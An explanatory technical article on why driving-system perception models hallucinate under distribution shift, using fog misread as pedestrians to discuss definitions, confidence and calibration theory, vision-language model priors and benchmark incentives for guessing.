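# Hallucination under distribution shift in driving systems: when fog is read as pedestrians

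## The fog example and the terms it needs

Automated driving systems use machine-learning models to turn camera images and other sensor data into a description of the road, and that description into steering and braking. A hallucination in such a system is an output that has the same form as a correct one but is not supported by the sensor data, such as a pedestrian reported on an empty road with a position and a confidence score. The risk can grow under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. For example, a model trained mostly on clear-weather data may identify a patch of fog as a person because it had few examples of fog to learn from.

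Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h on a foggy road, with another car one second behind it. Its cameras produce pale, low-contrast images. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, produces a cloud of points, some of which may come from droplets in the air. A perception model takes in both and returns a list of objects that includes two pedestrians 30 metres ahead, though nobody is there. The planner, the component that chooses the car's path and speed, receives only this list, so it makes the car brake hard, which would be the right response to two people in the lane.

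Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, one second (20 metres) apart, when the first brakes at 8 m/s², which would be correct if the pedestrians were real. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes just as hard. The second car hits the first about 2.4 seconds after the first starts braking, while moving 12 metres per second (43 km/h) faster than it. A gap of 30 metres would have been just enough to prevent the collision.

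The fog example is an illustration with round numbers, not a recorded crash. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) has a figure showing a similar case, in which a car uses a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers in text. The model suggests a petrol station that has closed, then plots a route against the flow of traffic. When asked to detect pedestrians in front of the vehicle, it reports nearby people who aren't there, which leads to an improper control action. The figure also illustrates what could go wrong rather than reporting a test, and its caption doesn't mention fog.

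### From sensors to brakes

*Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) describes the traditional chain as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns raw sensor data into labelled objects with positions. Prediction estimates each object's motion over the next few seconds, for example that a pedestrian near the kerb will soon be in the lane. Planning picks a path and a speed that avoid the predicted positions, and control converts the plan into pedal and steering commands. The design is attractive because engineers can build and test each stage separately, but errors accumulate from one stage to the next. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness, with later reasoning and control amplifying noise from perception.

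The interface between perception and the rest of the driving system can be very narrow. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which the control module receives only a matrix of vehicle coordinates and returns throttle, brake and steering-wheel angle. A false vehicle in that matrix has the same format as a real one, and the control algorithm has no picture to compare it with. Real systems usually pass along more data, such as confidence scores and tracks over time, but the modules after perception still don't observe the fog directly.

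An end-to-end model merges the stages into one network, which developers train as a whole to map sensor data to a driving path. Hu and colleagues distinguish vision-action models, which go straight from images to actions, from vision-language-action (VLA) models, which extend a VLM so that it also outputs a path or control commands. They write the general form of a VLA model as

$$a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta)),$$

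where $x$ stands for the inputs at time $t$, $F$ for the VLM with its learned weights $\theta$, and $H$ for the part that converts the VLM's internal representation into an action $a_t$. The action may be a series of future waypoints, or simply a steering angle, a throttle value and a brake value.

Merging the stages removes the hand-built interface, which is the obvious place to look for a phantom pedestrian. A vision-action model need not produce a list of objects, so the false pedestrians might show up only as unexplained braking. VLA models can describe the scene in words, which gives engineers something to read. The dual-system model is a middle design in which a VLM does the slow deliberation and a separate planner produces the motion. Hu and colleagues credit this arrangement with letting the planner enforce physical feasibility and safety constraints. These constraints are of limited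 help with fog, because an emergency stop for two imaginary people is physically feasible and breaks no rule about keeping clear of pedestrians.

### Phantoms, misses and wrong labels

A phantom object is one the system reports although nothing is there, which statisticians would call a false positive. In *VLADriveBench* (2026), a test of driving models, the VLA model ORION reported a phantom car at the coordinates (0, 30) so often that the researchers excluded those reports before computing its hallucination rates. Including them would have raised the rate in one pedestrian scenario to 84%. Even without them, ORION's rate was 72% when a pedestrian stood in the lane far ahead, compared with about 20% for two versions of another model, Alpamayo.

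A missed detection, or false negative, is the opposite error, in which the system fails to report something real on the road. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a dash-camera clip in which a motorcycle rides against the traffic, straight towards the camera. CrashChat, a video model, described a busy street in general terms and left out the motorcycle.

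Misclassification means that the system detects a real object but reports it as the wrong kind. Nascimento and colleagues mention a pedestrian labeled as a cyclist. The car still has an obstacle to avoid, but its prediction stage may assume the person is moving like a bicycle and predict that they will travel much farther in the next two seconds than someone on foot can.

Researchers often group phantoms with wrong labels. Nascimento and colleagues file the mislabelled pedestrian under "phantom perception", alongside objects that do not exist. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) describes "object hallucination" as the prediction of either non-existent or incorrect objects. This grouping is awkward for driving because braking for a mislabelled pedestrian is usually still sensible, while braking for nobody is not. A single rate that counts both is therefore a poor measure of how often the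 car will stop for no reason.

Some errors fit none of the three types well. The Alpamayo models had high hallucination rates in a scenario with a stopped car that did not block the road, mostly because they reported that the car was doing something it wasn't, such as overtaking in the left lane. They labelled the car correctly, but a false action can be nearly as bad for a planner as a phantom object.

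In the same foggy image, a detector can report a pedestrian who isn't there (a phantom) and fail to report a real one faded by the fog (a miss). The detector scores each candidate object and keeps those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold recovers faint pedestrians but also lets in more phantoms.

### What counts as a hallucination

Chakraborty and colleagues set out to write a definition that would cover question-answering, robotics and driving alike. On their account a hallucination is a generated output that conflicts with constraints, departs from the desired behaviour in deployment or is irrelevant to the task, and yet could pass as plausible. They break this into four properties that developers can measure:

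- compliance, which concerns hard constraints that the output must meet
- desirability, which concerns soft constraints, scored by a cost or reward function
- relevancy, meaning that the content stays within a defined set of topics
- plausibility, the resemblance in form between the output and normal samples.

In the fog example, a developer might require, as a hard constraint, that every listed object exist in the scene. The two pedestrians violate this constraint. They are also plausible, because they are listed in the usual format and at a place where pedestrians might well be.

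Nascimento and colleagues instead draw on psychology to define a hallucination as a failure of machine perception that appears as a perceptual experience, with the force and clarity of a genuine one, but without a corresponding stimulus in the environment. They focus on what reaches the control module and deliberately leave out the mechanism behind it. They could therefore inject six kinds of false perception into simulated driving and count the collisions without modelling any particular sensor.

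Both definitions require that the output look normal. This matters more than the difference in vocabulary, because a false pedestrian reported in the standard format raises no alarm, whereas a crashed sensor can.

The definitions differ in scope. Chakraborty and colleagues define hallucination relative to the developer's requirements for the system, so a bad decision based on a perfect view of the road can qualify. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) object to that kind of breadth in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They reserve the word for false claims about a reference world and treat a poor plan based on correct beliefs as a planning error. Formally, an output $y$ hallucinates if it contains at least one claim $c$ that is false in the reference world, given the input and a stated rule for settling conflicts between sources. For a driving system, the reference world would be the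 actual road. Applying all three definitions to a few cases shows how their classifications differ.

| Case | Chakraborty and colleagues | Nascimento and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog reported as two pedestrians | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Real pedestrian absent from the list | Hallucination, if the constraints demand a complete list | One of their six types, though it fits their definition badly | Hallucination only if the output claims that the road is clear |
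| Pedestrian labelled a cyclist | Hallucination, if the constraints demand correct labels | Hallucination, under "phantom perception" | Hallucination |
| Correct list, needless hard braking | Hallucination, if the braking looks plausible | Outside the definition | Planning error |

The second row fits the psychological definition poorly. A missed pedestrian is a stimulus without a perception, the reverse of what the definition describes, yet missed detection is one of the six types. The same case poses a different problem for Liu and colleagues. An empty list makes no explicit claim, so someone has to decide whether it counts as claiming that the road is empty. If the planner drives on when the list is empty, the practical effect is the same as if it did.

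One could also object to the word "hallucination" because fog is a real stimulus. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a paper on the theory of memory, gives the usual philosophical distinction: in a hallucination the representation does not correspond to the scene before the eyes, while an illusion misrepresents something that is there. Strictly, then, reading fog as people is an illusion. So is the error Nascimento and colleagues use as their own example, in which an insect on a camera lens became a giant fly in the reconstructed view around the car. The objection is fair, but the planner receives the same two pedestrians either way. It is useful mainly as a reminder that these errors have a physical cause in the input, which engineers can measure.

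### One word for chatbots and detectors

Most readers will know "hallucination" from chatbots that invent facts, but researchers were applying the term to object detectors before chatbots became popular. For *Hallucination In Object Detection*, Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021) marked the positions of 22 parts in each of 10,000 photographs of bicycles and recorded which parts were missing. They then counted how often three common detectors reported a part that was absent or hidden. RetinaNet and YOLOv3 reported about 20% of these missing parts roughly where the part should have been, and close to 80% when location was ignored. Faster R-CNN did much better, at 14% and 32%, although its average precision, the standard score for detectors, was about the same as RetinaNet's. Average precision changes little when a detector reports non-existent objects with low confidence, which is why,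 according to the researchers, the problem had attracted so little attention.

They suspected that the detectors exploit the regular layout of a bicycle, but left testing this for later. If they were right, it makes sense to use "hallucination" for both detectors and chatbots, because in both cases expectation fills in what the evidence leaves out, whether that is a wheel, a citation or a person in the fog. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) go further in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, arguing that the word suits sensory systems better than chatbots. They would call a chatbot's inventions confabulations, since no perception is involved, and keep "hallucination" for systems that turn a signal into an output, such as speech recognition. Whisper, a speech-to-text system, is more likely to insert words nobody spoke when the recording is silent or the speech unclear. Fog similarly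 obscures the scene a camera records.

Using the single word "hallucination" hides differences in mechanism. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* separates wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed from answers that are consistently wrong because of bad training data or a failure to generalise, and calls it unhelpful to put them in one category. A detector will normally return the same boxes for the same image, so its phantoms are more likely to be of the consistent kind (ORION's car at fixed coordinates is an extreme case), and a check for disagreement between repeated answers would catch little. Remedies differ too, as Liu and colleagues note while defending a shared definition: giving a model documents to consult helps greatly when the truth is in the documents but barely helps when the truth is the state of an environment. Driving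 falls in the second group, because no document records whether someone is standing in the road right now.

### Fog as a distribution shift

Let $x$ be the sensor data and $y$ what is really on the road. A detector learns from examples that follow some joint distribution $p(x, y)$, and a distribution shift is any change in that distribution between training and use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several forms. Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, so the inputs look different but the relationship between an input and what is on the road does not change. The paper's example is a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Under label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same, as when a car moves to a city with many more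 cyclists who look just like those in the training data. Under concept shift, $p(x)$ stays the same while $p(y \mid x)$ changes.

Hodge and colleagues list fog beyond the level designers anticipated as a cause of covariate shift. That seems right for light or moderate fog, because a pedestrian looks paler but is still recognisably a pedestrian. If fewer people walk in fog, $p(y)$ changes too, but that effect is probably smaller.

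Dense fog is harder to place. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

In fog thick enough to turn the image uniformly grey, the image looks the same whether or not somebody is standing in the lane, so $p(x \mid y)$ is nearly equal for every $y$. It cancels against $p(x)$, leaving $p(y \mid x) \approx p(y)$, which means the image no longer carries information about the road. If 2% of such scenes contain a pedestrian, the best possible model can only assign a 2% probability to a pedestrian being there, and more foggy training data will not improve on that. A confident prediction of either a pedestrian or a clear road is therefore unwarranted.

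Fog can also break the textbook condition for covariate shift. In clear-weather data, a smooth grey region might nearly always be a wall or an overcast sky, with nobody behind it who matters to the car. In fog, the same grey region may have a person behind it. To the extent that the model's internal features don't distinguish the two cases, the same input has a different meaning in fog, which is closer to concept shift. So "the model misread the fog" can describe two problems. Better training may help if the image still holds enough information and the model misuses it. If the information is gone, the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

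An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the training data represent. OOD inputs do not always cause hallucinations, and familiar inputs sometimes do. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (2024) found both cases in models that generate images of stained tissue. The same distinction applies to driving, where a detector may handle unfamiliar fog correctly and still report a pedestrian who isn't there in familiar sunny conditions.

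OOD is different from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which designers intend an automated driving system to work, including limits on weather, place and time of day. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its wording from the industry standard SAE J3016. Designers specify the ODD, whereas the training data determine what is out of distribution, so the two boundaries need not match. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the gap with traffic signs. For a car meant for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, while a rare European sign lies inside it even though the model may have had too few examples to learn it. Similarly, a car whose ODD excludes dense fog should not drive itself through it, but a car whose ODD permits light fog may still use a model trained on hardly any foggy images. This second problem is harder to notice because the car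 is operating within its specified limits.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs or conditions change. Machine-learning researchers often measure it on a single model, for instance by how much accuracy a detector loses as fog thickens. Nascimento and colleagues apply the term to the whole vehicle, which should keep operating correctly even when one part is faulty. By that standard, a car whose detector mistakes fog for pedestrians could still be robust if something between the detector and the brakes prevents two false pedestrians from causing an emergency stop without also discarding real ones.

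## Why a trained model can be confident about an unfamiliar input

Any component between a detector and the brakes needs a rule for which detections to act on, and the obvious basis for one is each detection's confidence score. Such a rule can easily discard a phantom pedestrian at 30% confidence, but not one at 97%. Whether fog tends to produce phantoms with low or high confidence depends on how the network computes confidence and how that computation behaves when an image is unlike the training data.

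### From scores to probabilities

A classifier ends with one number per class, called a logit. In the notation of Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, the network first turns the input $x$ into a list of features $G(x)$ and then computes, for each class $c$,

$$z_c(x) = w_c^\top G(x) + b_c.$$

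The weights $w_c$ set how much each feature counts towards the class. The bias $b_c$ is a constant that stays the same whatever the input. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y=c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}(x)}}.$$

These probabilities always add up to 1, so a classifier whose only classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car must divide all its probability among those three, even when the picture shows a cow. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so its output doesn't show whether any class fits well. With two classes, logits of 12 and 10 give the first class 88%, and so do logits of −3 and −5, although in the second case the features count against both classes.

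Object detectors can partly avoid this problem. Faster R-CNN includes "background" among its classes, while RetinaNet and YOLOv3 score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once. This helps more with cows than with fog, because the network learned what background looks like from the same clear-weather images as everything else, so fog is unfamiliar as background too. Rashid and colleagues point out more generally that nothing guarantees a model will assign an unfamiliar input to a "none" class.

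Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Likewise, about 70% of the pedestrians a detector reports at 70% confidence should exist. Calibration depends on the inputs as well as the model, so a network with the same weights can be well calibrated in clear weather and badly calibrated in fog.

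A common fix is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide all the logits by a constant $T$ chosen on held-out data. With $T=2$, the logits 12 and 10 become 6 and 5, and the model's confidence falls from 88% to 73%. But there is no reason to expect a $T$ that suits clear images to suit foggy ones, and Rashid and colleagues report that such calibration methods do not resolve overconfidence on OOD data.

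### Confidence far from the training data

The best-known theoretical result on this problem concerns ReLU networks, whose units pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network assigns some class a probability close to 1 for inputs far enough from the origin in almost any direction.

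The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise affine. Its input space divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The borders between regions are where some ReLU switches on or off.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ travels outwards along a straight line. Since the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and come back to it later, and since there are finitely many, it must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on the logit of class $k$ is

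$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the slope and the constant for that region. The constants stay fixed while the first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ pulls away from the rest. Its confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l \neq k} e^{\alpha\langle v_l - v_k,\, x\rangle + a_l - a_k}},$$

and because every exponent tends to minus infinity, the whole expression tends to 1.

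Suppose two classes have logits $1.2s$ and $0.7s$, where $s$ measures how far the input has moved. At $s=2$ the logits are 2.4 and 1.4, and the leading class gets a probability of 73%. At $s=10$ they are 12 and 7, and it gets 99.3%. The probability rises only because the input has become larger, even though it looks no more like the leading class. Temperature scaling delays the effect but doesn't remove it, since with $T=2$ the model still reaches 99.3% at $s=20$.

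The theorem requires that no two classes have exactly the same slope in a region, a condition Hein and colleagues call very weak. It does not cover radial basis function networks, in which each feature fades with distance from a stored training example. Far from all of these examples, the logits approach zero and each of $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. Rashid and colleagues add that the theorem also does not cover networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input to a standard size, because their logits stay bounded. Batch normalisation, which relies on sizes measured over the training data, may not prevent the problem. Transformers, the architecture behind most VLMs, normally use layer normalisation or something close to it, so the theorem applies mainly to convolutional detectors, although bounded logits can still be large enough to give 99% confidence.

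### Does the theorem fit fog?

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no camera image lies at $\alpha = 1000$. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, and they tested how much of the effect remains. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Then they clipped every value to the permitted range. Depending on the network, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence.

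These images are legitimate but strange. The network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, needed a median factor of 8.1, at which nearly nine in ten pixel values hit the maximum. The result is a mostly white picture with scattered darker specks. Fog does the opposite, reducing contrast by blending each pixel towards the same pale grey.

As fog thickens, images of all scenes converge on the same plain grey image. A ReLU network is continuous, so its outputs converge on the finite output it computes for that image. The theorem does not determine whether that output is confident or which class it favours. So although the theorem proves that a network can be highly confident without evidence, it gives little reason to think that fog causes such confidence.

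The tests by Hein and colleagues on ordinary but unfamiliar pictures are more useful here. They trained networks on four datasets and measured the average confidence in the top class on held-out images of the same kind, on other datasets, and on smoothed noise.

| Training data | Same kind of image | Other datasets | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (10 classes) | 99% | 49–82% | 46% |
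| House numbers (10 classes) | 98% | 72–73% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 95% | 74–80% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75% | 53–59% | 61% |

Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images in every case, but it stayed far above the 10% (1% for CIFAR-100) that a network should give when it has no basis for choosing a class. Confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images overlaps too much for a simple threshold to separate them. A threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10's own test images also accepts 78% of the house-number photographs, none of which shows anything from the network's list of classes.

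### Drift towards a default answer

The fall in confidence may be part of a wider pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards one fixed answer. This is roughly the answer a model would give if it had to respond without looking at the input at all. Formally, it is the constant that minimises the average training loss,

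$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i).$$

For an ordinary classifier, this constant is each class's share of the training labels. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common, it is 10% for each class.

The researchers tested the idea on eight datasets. For instance, they trained models on photographs and tested them on sketches, or trained them on skin images from patients in some countries and tested them on images from patients in others. One dataset consisted of Amazon reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not distinguish the two, and a score of 1 meant it could separate them perfectly. As this score rose, the models' predictions moved closer to the constant answer. The trend held for convolutional networks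 and a transformer, and for three loss functions. Models trained with one of these loss functions predict both a value and a margin of uncertainty. Their predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar inputs, which rules out the explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero.

They propose that after training, each layer's weights respond strongly to the small set of feature patterns that training images produce. An unfamiliar image's features match these patterns less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. In the logit formula, $G(x)$ is then small and the biases $b_c$ dominate, and in a trained network the biases add up to something close to the constant answer. This doesn't contradict Hein's theorem, because the theorem concerns different inputs, whose features grow without limit and outweigh the biases.

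In an invented example, a detector's pedestrian logit exceeds its background logit by $10g - 4$, where $g$ is the strength of the features from a real person. In clear weather $g=1$, so the difference is 6 and the detector reports the person with a score of 99.8%. When fog cuts $g$ to 0.4, the score drops to 50%. At $g=0.1$ it is under 5%, and the detector no longer reports the person.

Predictions did not always drift towards the constant answer. Adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool a network, produced stronger features than normal images and moved predictions away from the constant. A model that estimates age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but away from it when they added impulse noise, a scatter of extreme pixels. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet fully explain when the drift occurs. Their distance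 measure is informative only if the test sets contain roughly the same mix of labels.

Camera images in fog lose fine detail, as blurred ones do, which would make the drift more likely. Stray lidar returns from droplets look more like impulse noise. These are only analogies, and the experiments covered classification and regression, not object detection. If the pattern carries over, the direction of the error should depend on the model's default.

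A detector scores thousands of candidate boxes in each image, nearly all of them empty. If one training box in a thousand holds a pedestrian, the best default score for a box the detector can't interpret is a 0.1% chance of a pedestrian, far below any sensible detection threshold. Some training methods rebalance the boxes so that perhaps a quarter contain an object, but even then the default for any one object class stays below one half. This suggests that a detector that defaults to "background" should miss people in thick fog more often than it reports people who aren't there.

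That default isn't cautious, because the planner treats background as free road. Kang and colleagues showed that the choice of training target can make the default safer. They set up a task with a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5,$$

so the best constant choice is to abstain. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more and more as the images became stranger. An ordinary classifier with an abstain option almost never used it, since "abstain" was never the correct label for any training image.

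Language models show a similar drift, but their default comes from the answers attached to unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards, on multiple-choice questions. When the original model knew little about a question, the correct answer was always B or C, with each used half the time. On new questions, the model's answers approached that same split as the questions became less familiar. In another test, they labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that answer as new questions became less familiar. A control model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned at random to familiar and unfamiliar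 questions, and its use of the phrase did not vary with familiarity.

A VLM for driving might therefore learn to mention people by default. Suppose its fine-tuning data contain murky scenes that the original model could not interpret, paired with human-written descriptions that usually warn of pedestrians. In new fog, the fine-tuned model should tend to warn of pedestrians whether or not any are there. This is also an inference, and it is the opposite of the one for detectors, which would report nothing after losing the same information.

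### Shortcuts and leftover structure

The exception with the ageing faces suggests another cause of phantoms. Kang and colleagues suspect that their model had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. Impulse noise makes texture uneven, and the model predicted higher ages as they added more noise. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the label refers to. A shortcut can work well in familiar conditions, so ordinary test scores don't reveal it.

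A pedestrian detector could pick up similar shortcuts, such as a dark upright shape against a pale background, or anything narrow beside a kerb. In clear weather, fine detail distinguishes a person from a post. Fog removes that detail first and leaves the coarse outline, so the two look alike. The detector may then report the post as a pedestrian with full confidence, because the features it relies on are present and strong. The drift towards a default would not prevent this.

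Phantom pedestrians probably appear at particular spots only when some structure of this kind remains in the image. A convolutional detector applies the same weights at every position, so apart from effects near the edges, it should give a uniform grey image the same scores everywhere and report pedestrians all over the picture or none at all. A signpost, a headlight's glow or a thicker patch of mist would more easily explain two false people 30 metres ahead. This suggests that phantoms are more likely to come from moderate, uneven fog, while dense, even fog is more likely to cause missed pedestrians.

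A model can also use an object's surroundings as a shortcut. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset for locating hallucinations in the answers of VLMs, includes a pattern called concept association bias. A model shown a lemon beside an aubergine may call the lemon purple, because it associates purple with aubergines. An empty zebra crossing might likewise make a model more likely to report a pedestrian, much as the layout of a bicycle seemed to lead Kayhan and colleagues' detectors to report parts that weren't there.

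*From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that networks impose familiar content on meaningless input. The researchers fed 1.3 million images of pure random noise to CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, to find which features the noise had activated. Many of these features corresponded to recognisable things. Among 50,000 ordinary photographs, the ones that activated a given feature most strongly often shared a single theme. Some features could also change the model's output. When the researchers added such a feature to the processing of unrelated pictures, all 32 pictures in a test batch switched to the matching label.

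In a second experiment, the researchers cut ordinary images into patches and shuffled them. The smaller the patches, the more features became active, with up to 38 more than normal in the middle layers. Shuffling the words of a text had the same effect. The researchers also linked this activity to hallucination in text. They had Gemma 2B, a small language model, summarise 1,006 articles, and could predict with 73% accuracy whether a summary would be more or less faithful than the median from the model's internal activity while it read the article. Suppressing ten features in the worst quarter of cases lowered the average hallucination score from 0.91 to 0.72.

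Suresh and colleagues counted the active features in the middle layers, whereas Kang's team measured the strength of the signal in the later layers and the final predictions. This result therefore need not contradict the finding that unfamiliar inputs produce weak features, since many weak features can be active while the output still drifts to a default. The counts are also uncertain, because a tool fitted to ordinary images may need more of its features to describe unusual activity. Shuffling patches also creates sharp new edges, whereas fog softens edges, so the result may not carry over to fog. For vision, the work shows that features that could contribute to a false detection are active inside the network, but Suresh and colleagues demonstrated the step from such features to a false output only in text.

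### When the question outweighs the image

VLMs have an additional source of expectation, which is the text. *HalLoc* defines a language prior as the case where the wording of the question alone makes a false answer likelier than the true one,

$$P(A_{\text{hal}} \mid Q) > P(A \mid Q),$$

where $Q$ is the question, $A$ the correct answer and $A_{\text{hal}}$ the hallucinated one. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) lists strong language priors among the causes of hallucination, next to noisy training data and poor alignment between images and text.

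Bayes' rule shows why fog should make this worse. Suppose that 70% of a model's training answers to "What should the driver watch for?" mention pedestrians, so the odds are 7 to 3 before the model processes any image. A clear view of an empty road might be 100 times as probable when nobody is there as when somebody is, which lowers the probability of pedestrians to about 2%. In fog, the view of the same road might be only twice as probable, which lowers the probability only to about 54%. With no usable image, it stays at 70%. The model can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still report pedestrians who aren't there, because the 70% reflects how people write answers rather than how often pedestrians are on the road.

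Models do not always make full use of an image, even when it is clear. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points to a growing body of work on VLMs that appear to answer without using the picture. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two VLMs about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 ordinary photographs. For each wrong answer, they used a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity) to check whether the evidence for the right answer was present inside the model. They estimate that it was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Conservative lower bounds, which allow for mistakes by the probe, are 77.5% and 61.0%.

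Increasing the model's attention to the relevant part of the image then corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not. Fog presumably raises the proportion of errors without such evidence, since it destroys some of the evidence before the model can encode it. In light fog, though, a good share of a VLM's mistakes may still come from neglecting what the image contains, and a better camera would not fix those.

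A more general theory of distribution shift in these models comes from Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, who argue that such shifts are the fundamental cause of failures including hallucination. Their central quantity builds on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They take the mutual information between the inputs and the model's responses, and subtract the mutual information between the inputs and the correct responses:

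$$\text{EMI} = I(\text{input};\ \text{model's response}) - I(\text{input};\ \text{correct response}).$$

The subtraction corrects for some subjects allowing more varied answers than others. The paper proves an upper limit on how much this quantity can change between familiar and unfamiliar data, based on how far the images and text have shifted. In 61 test scenarios with four models, answers tended to be worse when the shifts were larger, and shifts in both image and text did more harm than either alone.

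The result supports a link between fog and poor answers in general, but it is less helpful for explaining phantoms, because the experiments scored answers by how often a judge model preferred them to a reference answer and did not count hallucinations. The theory's measure can also fail to distinguish a phantom from an admission of uncertainty in dense fog. If the question is fixed and the image is uniformly grey, the input contains no information about the correct response, so the second term is zero. The first term is also zero for any model that always gives the same answer, whether that is "two pedestrians ahead", which would make a car brake, or "I cannot tell", which would not. The measure therefore gives both models the same value.

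*OODBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models on unfamiliar images, found that prompting models to reason step by step lowered the scores of several, including GPT-4o. It suggests that the reasoning starts from a misreading of the image and then reinforces it. Those models are now old, but the same mechanism would be a problem for any driving model that reasons through the scene before choosing a path.

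### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that training fails to teach models to admit when they lack evidence in large part because of how the models are graded. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points for giving it and zero for abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

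They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for errors. With $t=0.9$ the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure then expects

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$$

and should abstain, while one that is 95% sure expects +0.5 and should answer.

The same paper argues that some errors arise even earlier, in pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text. Generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Where no pattern separates the two, as with the birthdays of obscure people, a calibrated model must sometimes be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,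 2026) restates the argument and contrasts such one-off facts with recurring regularities like grammar, which do not make errors unavoidable. Recognizing a person in light fog is more like learning grammar than memorizing a birthday, because fog changes appearances in a regular way that a model can learn from examples. The earlier paper names distribution shift as a separate cause of errors but gives no theorem for it.

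Critics have questioned how much incentives explain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that transformers have no built-in mechanism for detecting that information is missing, whatever the reward. In its experiments, an external component called the Oracle controlled when the model could answer, and the model gave no false answers. This shows that an external check can be enough to prevent false answers, but not that incentives play no part. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the fairer complaint that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment.

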